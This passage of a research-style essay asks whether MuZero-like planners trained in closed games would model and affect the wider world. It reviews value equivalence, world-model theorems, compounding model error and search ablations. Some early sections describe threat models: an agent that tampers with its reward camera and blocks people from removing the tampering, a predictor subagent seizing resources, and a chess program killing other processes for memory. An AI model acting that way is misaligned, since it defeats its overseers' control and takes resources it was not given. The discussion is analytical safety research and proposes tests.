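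Yudkowsky doubted that environments would be the bottleneck, because posing a hard problem usually takes much less effort than solving it. This is true of Go, whose rules fit on a page, but less clear for the open world, where part of the difficulty comes from effects that no designer thought to include. He also objected to Ngo's list, because he could imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, before the world was in danger, but considered designing nanomachinery a very different problem.

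Ngo predicted that systems would become superhuman at theorem-proving and programming before they learned to plan across domains. His prediction would hold if superhuman systems in those fields stayed as tied to their training tasks as Go programs are. Language models have since made the most progress on his list, but they learned from text about the whole world, so their progress is little evidence of whether a planner trained on games would generalise.

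### A model that stops at the edge of the computation

Even a capable planner might treat its own computation as the only thing its actions affect. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), a paper on AI that imitates people, gives a reason to expect this in its reply to a 2008 argument by Yudkowsky. He argues that a very good predictor has to decide where to direct its attention. Some part of it, which Cohen and Hutter call the subagent, might make these decisions with accuracy as its goal, and might conclude that taking over the world's resources would improve accuracy.

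Cohen and Hutter compare two models that the subagent could have of its own actions. In Model N, an action affects only the computation it belongs to, and its effects end when the computation does. In Model M, the action changes the state of a physical computer on Earth, and the effects spread from there. Either model can include a detailed picture of the outside world, since the subagent has to help predict people, but only Model M connects the subagent's actions to that picture.

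Engineers build computers so that a running program does not disturb its surroundings. The subagent will therefore never have seen its actions affect anything outside before the computation finished, and both models fit its experience equally well. If D stands for that experience, Bayes' rule gives

P(M | D) / P(N | D) = P(M) / P(N).

The evidence does not change the odds between the two models, and Occam's razor favours the simpler one. In a common mathematical version of the razor, each extra bit needed to describe a model halves its prior probability. If Model M takes 20 more bits to describe than Model N, its odds against Model N are about one to a million.

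Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M is more complicated than a good description of Earth, even though Earth includes the computer that runs the subagent. A model used to choose between actions has to predict the result of each one, including those the subagent will never take. A description of Earth contains only the action that really happens, so Model M must also specify how each alternative would alter the computer.

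The argument applies even more easily to MuZero playing chess, because its training data describes no outside world that it could connect to its moves. The argument stops applying once a planner's actions visibly affect the world. A robot observes such effects at every step, so Model N cannot explain its experience. An intermediate case is a system trained on many texts about computers that has acted only inside a sealed one. It already has concepts of processors and networks, so Model M may need only a few extra bits. Cohen and Hutter show that Model M needs extra bits, but they don't measure how many.

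An experiment could take a planner that has only acted inside a sealed program and give it a new command with effects outside that program. If the planner ignored the command until it had seen those effects by accident, that would support Cohen and Hutter. If it used the command deliberately the first time, it must already have had something like Model M.

### A chess program that gains memory

Cohen and Hutter assume that a computation rarely affects its surroundings by accident. An online discussion of goal-directed AI includes an example in which a chess program might do so repeatedly. Suppose the programmer forgets to limit the size of the search tree. When the computer runs out of memory, the operating system may shut down another program to free space. The search can then examine more positions, so the chess program plays better. Training reinforces whatever came before the wins, so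 the network might learn to widen the tree early in the game until the operating system shuts down other programs, and to use the extra memory from then on.

The program never represents the other programs. The person who proposed the example conceded that AlphaZero's network might not be able to detect the benefit, and that a variant in which the network directly controls the growth of the tree would be more likely to. Another participant replied that the example was a leaky abstraction, since the programmer thinks of the search as pure mathematics, but it runs on a real machine whose details can affect the result. The problem depends entirely on how the operating system manages memory, and a simple cap would prevent it without any theory of goals.

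This reply seems right under Arbital's definition. The program forecasts the consequences of chess moves, but it does not forecast that shutting down another program will free memory. It is only a pseudoconsequentialist about memory, with a habit that happened to win. MuZero as published would not develop even this habit, because its number of simulations per move is fixed and spare memory would not give it any more search.

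The example shows that a program playing a game with closed rules may not itself be closed. It also weakens Cohen and Hutter's premise for badly built systems, because a leak that happens often enough will affect training, even if only through better results.

Changing how the machine handles memory would show whether such a program was planning. Suppose the operating system now shuts down the chess program itself when memory runs out. A program acting from learned habit would keep widening its tree until it was shut down. A program with a model of memory that included the change could predict the shutdown and look for another way to get more memory.

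### When the reward is part of the world

In chess, winning the game and receiving the reward for a win always happen together, so we cannot tell from training which of the two a value function has learned to track. More generally, Byrnes points out that many value functions fit the same history of rewards and differ only in new situations. One that assigns high value to the reward signal itself always fits. Similarly, a penalty for lying can teach a system either to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught.

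Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne worked out what an advanced planner might do about this ambiguity in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that the reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that it is the number the camera sees. The agent could test which is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

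Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent expects to act for 1,000 more steps, and it would lose 0.1 in reward by trying the card. Even if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1%, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4, so the test is worth making. The card will work, because the reward comes from what the camera sees. The agent then gets the most reward by keeping the card in place and preventing people from removing it.

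This conclusion requires an agent that forms hypotheses at least as well as people do and can judge when information is worth seeking. MuZero has a single learned model and explores partly through random noise, without trying to answer specific questions. It would probably discover the card only by accident. After a few such accidents, though, its model would predict a high reward for raising the card, and its search would start to favour that action. Even rare opportunities of this kind could matter, because a planner can make them common by steering towards them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that results can be very bad when the reward differs only rarely from what the designers want.

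A planner that understands its reward channel will not necessarily tamper with it. Byrnes notes that many people avoid addictive drugs, even though the drugs would be rewarding, because they judge the plan by their present values and don't want to become addicted. *Embedded Agency* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, draws a related distinction between agents that choose whatever will produce the most reward signal and agents that score the predicted outcome with their current utility function, and so gain nothing from falsifying the signal. MuZero is closer to the first kind, because training fits its reward and value predictions to the signal. Until tampering appears in its data, though, nobody can tell from the training loss alone how those predictions would generalise to it.

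*Embedded Agency* also contrasts an agent playing a video game, which is outside the game and affects it only through the controls, with an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. MuZero's equations describe the first kind of agent. In sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), the action is an external input, and the latent state need not represent the program that chose it. The search also assumes that MuZero will still be running to choose the next action. If a robot running MuZero could switch itself off, its search would keep choosing imagined actions after an imagined shutdown, as it does after checkmate. MuZero could learn that switching off ends its rewards, but only from training that included shutdowns.

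Cohen and Hutter argue that separating inputs from outputs is not a philosophical mistake, because any model used to compare actions must take those actions into account somehow. This seems correct, but a model with suitable inputs may still lack the facts about the agent and its reward that an embedded planner would need.

Researchers could test this in a simulated world that contains the device that issues the reward. They would train the agent with the device out of reach and then give it access. If the agent tampered with the device at the first opportunity, without ever having gained from doing so before, that would be good evidence that the planner's model extends to the source of its reward. If the agent left the device alone, researchers would need to check what its model predicted. If the model predicted that tampering would bring more reward and the agent still carried on with its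 task, the result would count against Cohen, Hutter and Osborne. If the model made no such prediction, their argument would remain untested.

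## What theorems say about models used for planning

The arguments so far depend on what a planner's model has to contain. Byrnes assumes a model that can come to represent any part of the world, while Cohen and Hutter give reasons to expect one that represents nothing outside the computation. Since 2020, researchers have proved theorems about when a planner's model must be accurate and when it can leave things out. These theorems describe idealised agents, but their premises are explicit, so we can check whether they hold in a game and in the open world.

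### Models that only need the right values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the idea of a value-equivalent model exact with the Bellman operator, a formula that improves a guess about the value of each state by looking one step ahead:

T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ].

Here v is the guess, A is the action that π picks, S′ is the next state, and E averages over anything random. If γ is 0.9 and a step earns nothing and leads to a state with a guessed value of 1, the operator returns 0.9. Applying it repeatedly makes any initial guess converge to the policy's true values.

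A learned model has its own Bellman operator, which uses the model's rewards and next states instead of the real ones. Grimm and colleagues call the model value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and set of functions v, if its operator and the environment's give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. A value equivalent model can still predict the wrong next states.

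Each new policy or function makes this requirement harder to satisfy. In an environment with |S| = 10 states and |A| = 4 actions, a table of transition probabilities has 360 free entries, since the ten probabilities for each state and action must add up to 1. With m policies and k functions, all suitably independent, at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) entries remain free. That leaves at most 200 for four policies and five functions, and none for four policies and ten functions, in which case only the true model meets the requirement.

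Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, studied a looser requirement. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if it gives each policy its true value. Many models can meet this requirement, even when the set contains every possible policy. In a grid world of four rooms, one such model included many diagonal moves that are impossible in the real grid, but the errors balanced out and every policy kept its correct value.

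If the set includes every deterministic policy (every rule that assigns one fixed action to each state), the best policy in the model is also the best policy in the environment. Leaving out even one can break this guarantee, because the missing policy might be the only optimal one and the model might undervalue it.

Grimm and colleagues then connected the theory to MuZero. For a simplified version of its loss, they proved that

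C · (average loss) ≥ (error in the model's values for π)²,

where C is a positive constant and π is the policy that generated the training data. Their version squares the errors, omits the term for predicted policies, and assumes that the search's value estimates equal the network's. A low loss then guarantees accurate values for π.

But π is only one policy, and for the planning guarantee the condition must hold for every deterministic policy. Even the small environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰ of these, or about a million. Search is useful because it considers departures from the current policy, which the inequality does not cover. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by also training the model on the values of stored past policies, which gave a small but significant improvement across 57 Atari games.

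*λ-models* (2023) and *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) prove that minimising MuZero's value loss can give the wrong values when outcomes are random, even if the model has the true probabilities. This problem does not arise in chess, where the rules fix the result of each move. For example, a coin toss might lead to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. In training, the model samples one toss and the environment another, and the loss compares the value of the model's state with the return from the real one. Whichever state the model samples, the real return is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so the loss is lowest when both states have a value of 0.5.

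*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) also says that value equivalence is linked to a simplified version of MuZero's loss. Only measurements can show how value-equivalent the trained network is.

### A room with a door and a lamp

Suppose an agent stands two steps from a door, in a room with an unlit lamp. It can walk one step towards the door, or press a button that turns the lamp on or off. Reaching the door earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent's model tracks its position but not the lamp, so in the model, pressing the button only uses up a step.

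| Actions | True return | Return in the model | Lamp at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, walk | 0.9 | 0.9 | Off |
| Press, walk, walk | 0.81 | 0.81 | On |
| Press, press, walk, walk | 0.729 | 0.729 | Off |

The model correctly predicts the return of every sequence of actions, so planning with it finds the fastest way out. Suppose the goal changes to leaving the lamp on. Pressing the button does not change the model's latent state, so the model must assign the same value whether the lamp is on or off, and the planner has no reason to press the button. Retraining only the reward prediction would not help, because the latent state contains no information about the lamp.

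Grimm and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the state has two parts, x and y, and the values of the policies in question depend only on x, a properly value-equivalent model can assign any behaviour to y. The condition excludes policies whose actions depend on the lamp. For example, a policy of walking only while the lamp is lit would never reach the door from a dark room, so its value depends on the lamp.

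A model learned for one reward may not work for another, as with the pawn count in the earlier chess example. Planning about the world requires a model that can predict many outcomes, because new subgoals arise along the way. For example, the agent may find a door locked and need to turn on a lamp to see the keyhole, even though the lamp never affected its reward in training.

Some rewards do force a model to track everything. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) asked when an agent's Q-values, its estimates of the return after each action, determine the environment's dynamics. In a deterministic environment, an action's Q-value equals the reward for arriving in the next state plus that state's discounted value. If this sum is different for every state, the Q-value identifies the next state. The door reward doesn't meet this condition because the sum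 is the same whether the lamp is on or off. A small bonus for being in a lit room would make the two sums differ.

Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite deterministic environment, one generic reward is enough, such as a reward that gives every state its own random number. The reward in chess is far from generic. With perfect play, every chess position is worth 1, 0 or −1, so exact values would sort all positions into three groups. MuZero's estimates are more finely graded, but its training does not require two different positions to have different values.

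Random outcomes require more goals. Suppose an action can lead to three states, for which the sum is 0, 0.5 and 1, and its Q-value is 0.5. The action might always lead to the middle state, or to each of the others half the time. A second goal, with different sums for the three states, could distinguish these two cases. In general the number of goals has to match the number of states, although fewer were enough in practice. In three versions of a four-room grid, Letcher and colleagues recovered the dynamics almost perfectly with 1 goal when movement was deterministic, 4 when there was wind, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

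Their experiment with a simulated robot arm is evidence against reading the lamp example too broadly. They trained an agent on only four goals, all about the arm's position, and extracted a model from its Q-values. Policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at reaching particular speeds of rotation, even though none of the training goals involved speed. This is probably because predicting the arm's next position requires tracking its speed. The lamp has no such connection to the door. A model learned for one reward may therefore transfer well to outcomes physically linked to that reward, but badly to side effects that never influenced it.

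### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works, even if its designers never gave it a model. Their proof starts from the agent's abilities instead of its training loss.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state, the transition probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent chooses each action deterministically, based on its goal and the history so far. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

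The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. For n greater than 1, anyone who can query the agent's policy can compute an estimate P̂ with

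|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an outcome with a probability of 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at depth 11, 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. For rare outcomes, the error bound can exceed the probability itself. At depth 101, the bound for an outcome with a probability of 0.01 is about 0.015, so the agent need not have learned that the outcome can happen.

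The proof recovers these probabilities by making the agent choose between two bets. Suppose the lamp's button works 70% of the time. The agent's goal is to press it ten times and have it work either at most r times or more than r times. Each bet begins with a different action, so the agent's first action shows which bet it chose.

When r is 6, an optimal agent chooses "more than six", which has a 65% chance of success. When r is 7, it switches to "at most seven", which has a 62% chance. It would switch at this point only if the button worked between about 65% and 74% of the time, so an observer can infer that the probability is in that range. More presses would narrow the range, which is why deeper goals give better estimates.

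This method works only on an agent that accepts goals about the button. An agent trained only to reach the door will walk there however often the button works, so we can't learn anything about the button from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues note that fully determining the dynamics requires knowing the agent's policy for multiple goals. They also prove that an agent that is optimal only for goals one step ahead need not have learned any of the probabilities. To turn on the lamp at the next step, for example, it only needs to know which action is most likely to work.

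When MuZero plays chess, its only goal is to win, and it has no input for setting a different one. The theorem therefore sets no minimum on what its model must contain, although the model may contain more than training required.

Even for a general agent, the theorem shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the dynamics. Richens and colleagues state that it does not show that the agent uses that information to plan. An enormous lookup table with a good action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without forecasting anything, which would make it a pseudoconsequentialist by Arbital's definition.

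### Extensions and objections from 2026

Competence at every goal is a strong requirement, since real agents often do well at some tasks and fail completely at others. Richens and colleagues tested agents that failed completely at some goals in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) supports this with a proof that assumes only good average performance on a suitable set of test goals.

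The assumption that the agent is competent cannot be dropped altogether. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), if an agent falls far enough short of the best possible performance, one can construct a false model of the environment in which its behaviour looks competent. A model inferred from the behaviour of an agent that is failing in the open world might therefore describe a world in which the agent's actions would make sense, instead of the world it is in.

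Partial observation seems a more serious obstacle, because an agent in the open world never sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided δ is below one half. It also shows that far fewer goals are enough, each a choice between only two sequences.

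The extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls counterintuitive. It holds because the goals concern the real state and have no deadline. An agent that cannot see the button can move at random until it has pressed the button ten times. It will succeed as often as any other agent could, though it may not find out that it has succeeded. The only decision that matters is which bet to choose at the start, and for that the agent needs to know how often the button works.

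Cifuentes points out that the result could fail if slow success counted for less. It does fail for some goals about observations. If everything looks the same, an agent can be optimal at producing the right observations without knowing anything about the world. This matters for agents that learn from measured signals. In the earlier example of a camera reading a number off a box, a goal about the camera's image is a goal about observations, so an agent might be good at achieving it without knowing what is in front of the camera.

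Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to generalise across many real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. If a domain is too unpredictable or complicated to model, nobody can guarantee that an agent will succeed at long tasks there, and the agent will have to keep learning as it acts. Their theorem supports the view of alignment writers who expect very general agents to have world models, but it gives no reason to think that such agents will be easy to build.

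### How one-step errors grow

A learned model of the open world will contain errors, and a standard bound describes how much they can distort a plan's value. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them exactly. Let ε be the largest amount of probability that the model misplaces among next states in a single step.

No state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so misplacing ε of the probability changes the expected value of the next state by at most ε/(1 − γ). The model may also be wrong about the value of that next state. If D is the largest error in the value of any state under a given policy, then

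D ≤ γ( ε/(1 − γ) + D ), and therefore D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

This is a version of the simulation lemma, a result from 2002. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the error is at most 0.9, and the highest possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 99 and the highest possible value to 100. With γ = 0.997, which MuZero used in Atari, the bound is about 1,108. That exceeds the highest possible value of 333, so the bound guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, and real errors can be much smaller.

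The more steps a model predicts, the more likely it is to make an error. If it has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, over 5 steps. This rises to about 39% over 50 steps and about 96% over the 330 steps of MuZero's Atari horizon. Real errors are rarely independent, and many do not affect the result. For example, a model that misplaces a pawn may still predict the winner correctly.

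Model errors matter more when a planner searches for the best option. Suppose 1% of possible plans look excellent only because the model is wrong about them. A planner that examines 100 independent plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one of these, and it will probably choose that plan over those the model evaluates accurately. MuZero's averaging helps somewhat, because later simulations of the same move can correct a single overestimate. Averaging does not help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

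*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies this problem in general. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. If policies can change with time, every model that affects the choice of policy either ranks them all correctly or reverses at least one pair. A reversal may be harmless, since the planner may never choose between those two policies, or the difference between them may be tiny. The paper therefore also analyzes the case where only reversals above a chosen size count, and uses a tighter form of the simulation lemma to calculate a planning horizon within which none that large can occur.

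Planning again after every real action helps too. MuZero starts each search from a new observation, so its errors build up within one search but not over a whole game. This works well if a mistaken first step is easy to correct, but much less well if it cannot be undone.

### A world larger than the agent

More training can reduce a model's errors, but in the open world it probably cannot remove them. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton described the big world hypothesis, which holds that for many problems the world is far larger than the agent. An agent much smaller than its world can never hold an exact model of it, however long it trains.

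A computer can hold an exact model of how chess works, although it could not store the value of every position. The rules fit in a short program. Each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so 4 bits are enough for a square and 256 bits for a board, with a few more for details such as castling rights.

The open world includes the agent's own computer. A complete description of the world would have to include the contents of that computer's memory, so it could not fit in that memory with room left for everything else. A larger computer also makes the world larger. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) develops this view of the hypothesis. Its abstract describes an agent that is constrained by being part of its environment "regardless of its capacity".

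A planner can do well without an exact model, since people do. Value equivalence explains how a small model can be good enough if it ignores whatever does not affect the reward, but the outcomes that matter must then be fixed in advance by the designer or the training process. The theorem of Richens and colleagues shows, however, that an agent needs a more accurate model to pursue more and deeper goals. A planner for the open world would have to compromise between a small model and an accurate one, and keep revising its model as its goals and surroundings change.

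### Which premises carry over from games

The table compares the main premises of these results with a closed game such as chess and with the open world.

| Result | Premise | Closed game | Open world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value-equivalent model is enough for planning | The same reward applies throughout | Yes | Goals and subgoals change |
| The same | The model is right about every deterministic policy | Not guaranteed, but practice can test the ones that search favours | Many policies are too slow or dangerous to test |
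| General agents contain world models | Finite, unchanging and fully visible environment | Yes in chess | No |
| The same | Every state is reachable from every other | Only with resets | Some changes are permanent |
| The same | The agent is competent at many multi-step goals | Possible, but not true of MuZero | Has to be shown for each agent |
| The simulation lemma | A known limit on error for every state and action | Can be checked against the rules | Unknown for untried actions |
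| An exact model is possible | The agent has room for the dynamics | Yes | No, if the big world hypothesis is right |

The agent's knowledge stays valid only if the environment doesn't change. The rules of chess are fixed, but people and institutions change, sometimes in response to the agent. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. If two things always occur together, an agent can predict them without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once somebody intervenes on one of them.

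Chess meets the condition that every state is reachable, but only because the game can start again. Within a single game, pawns do not move backwards and captured pieces do not return. The proof relies on restarts because it requires an agent to come back and try the same action dozens of times. In the open world, an agent may get only one attempt at an action that destroys a machine or loses someone's trust, so it could not learn the probability of that outcome from repeated trials or a large set of practice goals.

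## Game scores, and how much of them comes from search

A model that predicts only rewards and values can be wrong about much of a game and still be good enough to win it. MuZero's scores measure how well this works in practice, but we can't tell from them how much search contributes, because a trained network can play from its policy without searching. To find out, researchers have varied the amount of search, switched it off at different stages, and replaced the learned model with the real game.

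### The 2019 results

Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero with AlphaZero, running both at 800 simulations per move. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. It was slightly stronger in Go, despite using less computation for each position in its search tree. They suggested, without testing the idea directly, that a latent state may store the results of earlier computation, so that each further application of the dynamics function g deepens the program's analysis of the position.

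Atari games count points in very different ways, so comparing them requires a common scale. The usual one sets random play at 0% and a human tester at 100%:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random).

In Ms. Pac-Man, random play scores 307 points, the human tester 6,952 and MuZero 243,401, which gives MuZero a normalised score of about 3,659%. The table shows the median and mean over all 57 games.

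| Program | Frames per game | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | Not reported |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

R2D2 and LASER are model-free programs, which learn a policy or values directly from play without predicting what an action leads to. Google DeepMind (2020) wrote that model-free programs had the best Atari results until MuZero.

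The median doesn't show that MuZero failed completely in some games. It scored below the human tester in six of the 57 games, and in two of those, Skiing and Solaris, it did worse than random play. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0, compared with 4,753 for the tester and 2,061 for R2D2. That game gives no points until the player makes a long series of correct moves. A program that never gets that far has no rewards to learn from, so its model doesn't learn to predict them and its search has no basis for preferring one plan to another. MuZero averaged only 57 points even when started from positions that human experts had reached. Rewards this hard to find by accident are probably common in the open world.

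### Longer searches in Go and Atari

In Go, MuZero trained with 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds. Schrittwieser and colleagues then gave the trained program up to 10 seconds per move, or roughly 80,000 simulations at the same speed. Its strength kept rising, and it matched AlphaZero, which had the same time and the exact rules. Longer searches tend to reach deeper positions, but training had unrolled the model only five steps at a time. If the model's errors had grown quickly with depth, AlphaZero should have pulled ahead. This result is strong evidence that a learned model can replace the exact rules, at least for winning at Go and for the positions that a strong player's search visits.

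In Atari, MuZero's average score rose slightly as simulations increased to about 100, twice the number used in training, then levelled off and fell a little with much longer searches. MuZero already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to playing from the policy alone. DeepMind presumed that search helped less than in Go because the Atari model was less accurate. Alternatively, the policy may already have learned most of what search could find, in which case even a perfect model would add little.

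Search made a larger difference during training. DeepMind trained several networks on Ms. Pac-Man with different numbers of simulations per move, then tested them all with 50. The networks trained with more search improved faster and scored much higher. Still, six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough to learn an effective policy. DeepMind also trained the same network by Q-learning, a model-free method that learns the value of each action from the rewards that follow it. That version, which used no search, learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score.

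### Switching off one use of search at a time

MuZero uses search to compute the policy's training targets, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions when it is tested. The actions it chooses during training determine what data it collects. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues measured each of these uses of search separately in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020).

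The study used eight tasks. Two were the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Hero, and a third was Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man that generates a new maze for each game. The fourth was Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The fifth was Go on a small 9 × 9 board against Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level. The other three were simulated control tasks, which were swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a cheetah run and making a humanoid stand.

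The researchers then trained versions of MuZero that used the full tree for only some purposes. Versions that computed their targets without the full tree looked only one step ahead, and those that chose actions without search drew them from the policy prior. Scores run from 0 for an untrained network to 100 for full MuZero.

| Version | Full search for targets | Search for actions in training | Search for actions in tests | Median score |
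|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7 |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training. A program that searches throughout training but not during testing keeps about 90% of its median score. Better training targets and better data help by similar amounts, and combining them helps more than either alone.

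The targets help because search compares several actions from the same situation, whereas ordinary experience shows only what followed the action the program took. After millions of updates towards the search's choices, the policy often picks a good move immediately. Using search to choose actions during training also helps, because better play takes the program into situations a weaker player would rarely reach.

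The median conceals large differences between tasks. The table starts with the tasks that lose most when search stops after training.

| Task | Learn+Data | Data | Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6 | 27.7 | −0.1 |
| 9 × 9 Go | 55.5 | 34.5 | 48.8 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 92.5 | 57.7 | 46.0 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 75.7 | 88.8 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 104.9 | 67.6 |
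| Hero | 100.3 | 109.4 | 91.9 |

In Go, full MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, but the version that stopped searching after training won only 40%. Removing search at test time also cut the Acrobot score by about two thirds, but made almost no difference in Hero and Minipacman. In Sokoban, a version trained with one-step targets solved nothing, even though it had searched for every action during training.

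Deep search was also often unnecessary. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps during training, the policies still did reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees improved performance in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pac-Man, but reduced it in Minipacman. Beyond the current position, the formula that balances promising moves against rarely tried ones mattered only in Go. In the other tasks, the search could sample later moves from the policy prior without any loss.

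These results make it harder to infer planning from a game score. The Ms. Pac-Man agent that stops searching gets over 90% of the full score, even though it forecasts nothing when it acts and is therefore a pseudoconsequentialist by Arbital's definition. Forecasts shaped its policy during training, but an observer who saw only the score could not tell whether it was still making them. Hamrick and colleagues add that popular benchmarks may not require much sophisticated reasoning. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how useful search would be in a task that does.

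### Replacing the learned model with the real game

Hamrick and colleagues also let fully trained programs search with the environment's own simulator instead of the learned model. If model errors had been limiting search in Atari and similar tasks, this should have produced large gains.

Across all tasks except Go, searching with the learned model at test time scored about 7 percentage points higher than using the policy alone. Raising the number of simulations to 625 left the median score about 5 points below the usual setting, perhaps because the model's errors compounded. With the real simulator, longer searches raised the median by only about 2 points. The exception was Ms. Pac-Man, where the score more than doubled, but some of that gain came from hidden information. The simulator tracks when the ghosts will stop being edible, which the few frames the program receives don't show. So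 in most of these tasks, a better model would not have helped much.

Another test shows why. Breadth-first search tries every available action in turn, ignoring the policy prior, and then chooses the one with the highest value. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each once. A program that chose this way played much worse than the policy alone, even when the simulator made every prediction exact.

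The remaining errors were in the value estimates. The network had learned values mostly for positions reached in its own play, so its estimates for other positions were unreliable. For example, it might give a value of 0.9 to a position where a box is stuck in a corner, because it has hardly ever trained on such positions. A search that follows the policy prior will rarely reach that position, but breadth-first search will reach it and rank it highly. This illustrates the theoretical result that planning is safe only if the model is right about every deterministic policy, including those the program never uses.

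A high score therefore shows only that the model and the values are good enough for this reward and near this program's usual play. Either might fail for a different goal, or for the same goal in situations that the program's play avoids. The Sokoban result also suggests that a planner like MuZero would need both an accurate model of the world and sound judgements of situations it had never been in to plan about the world.

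Hamrick and colleagues checked whether the pattern depended on MuZero's freedom to ignore details of its observations. They retrained some versions with an extra loss that made the latent state reconstruct the observations. These versions usually began to improve sooner, and the Acrobot version that used search only to compute its training targets began to score, but search played much the same role as before. They also tried new mazes in Minipacman, where search with the learned model gave only very slight gains.

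### More actions than a search can list

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits MuZero with influencing later work on data efficiency, offline learning, random environments and complex action spaces. Most of these later methods still search inside a learned model but relax one of the conditions that games provide.

The original MuZero needs a set of actions small enough to list. A simulated humanoid with 21 joint controls has far too many. Even if each control had only five settings, there would be 5²¹ combinations, or nearly 500 trillion. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, whose search considers only a small random sample of actions at each position.

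It draws K actions according to the policy prior, so likely actions appear more often. If the search then used the prior again in its selection formula, it would favour those actions twice. Sampled MuZero corrects for this by using

π̂(a) = π(a) · β̂(a) / β(a),

where π is the prior, β is the distribution that the actions came from and β̂(a) is the share of the K draws that produced action a. When the program samples from the prior itself, β equals π and the formula reduces to β̂(a). An action that comes up twice in ten draws gets a weight of 0.2. Hubert and colleagues prove that estimates based on such samples approach those for the full set of actions as K grows, with a typical error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

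On a full-sized Go board, a player has 362 possible moves. Sampled MuZero played almost as well as ordinary MuZero while considering only 50 of them at each position. It also learned to control a simulated humanoid with 56 action dimensions, where it beat earlier published results after less than a tenth as much practice.

Sampling makes the search less likely to consider unusual actions. An action with a prior of 0.001 has only about a 5% chance of appearing among 50 draws, and the search can choose only from the actions drawn. As in the original MuZero, random noise at the current position improves the odds during training. Leaving out unlikely actions is reasonable in a well-practised game, because moves that look poor usually are poor, but less so in the open world.

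Hubert and colleagues also used the Real-World RL Suite, a set of simulated control tasks with complications such as delays, missing observations and randomness, at three levels of difficulty. On the humanoid task, Sampled MuZero scored 289 at the easy level, where the best competing method scored 103, and 109 at the medium level, where no other method reached 2. At the hard level it scored 1.2, no better than the others. The sampled search can control a body with many joints, but it failed on this task when the complications were most severe.

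### Chance

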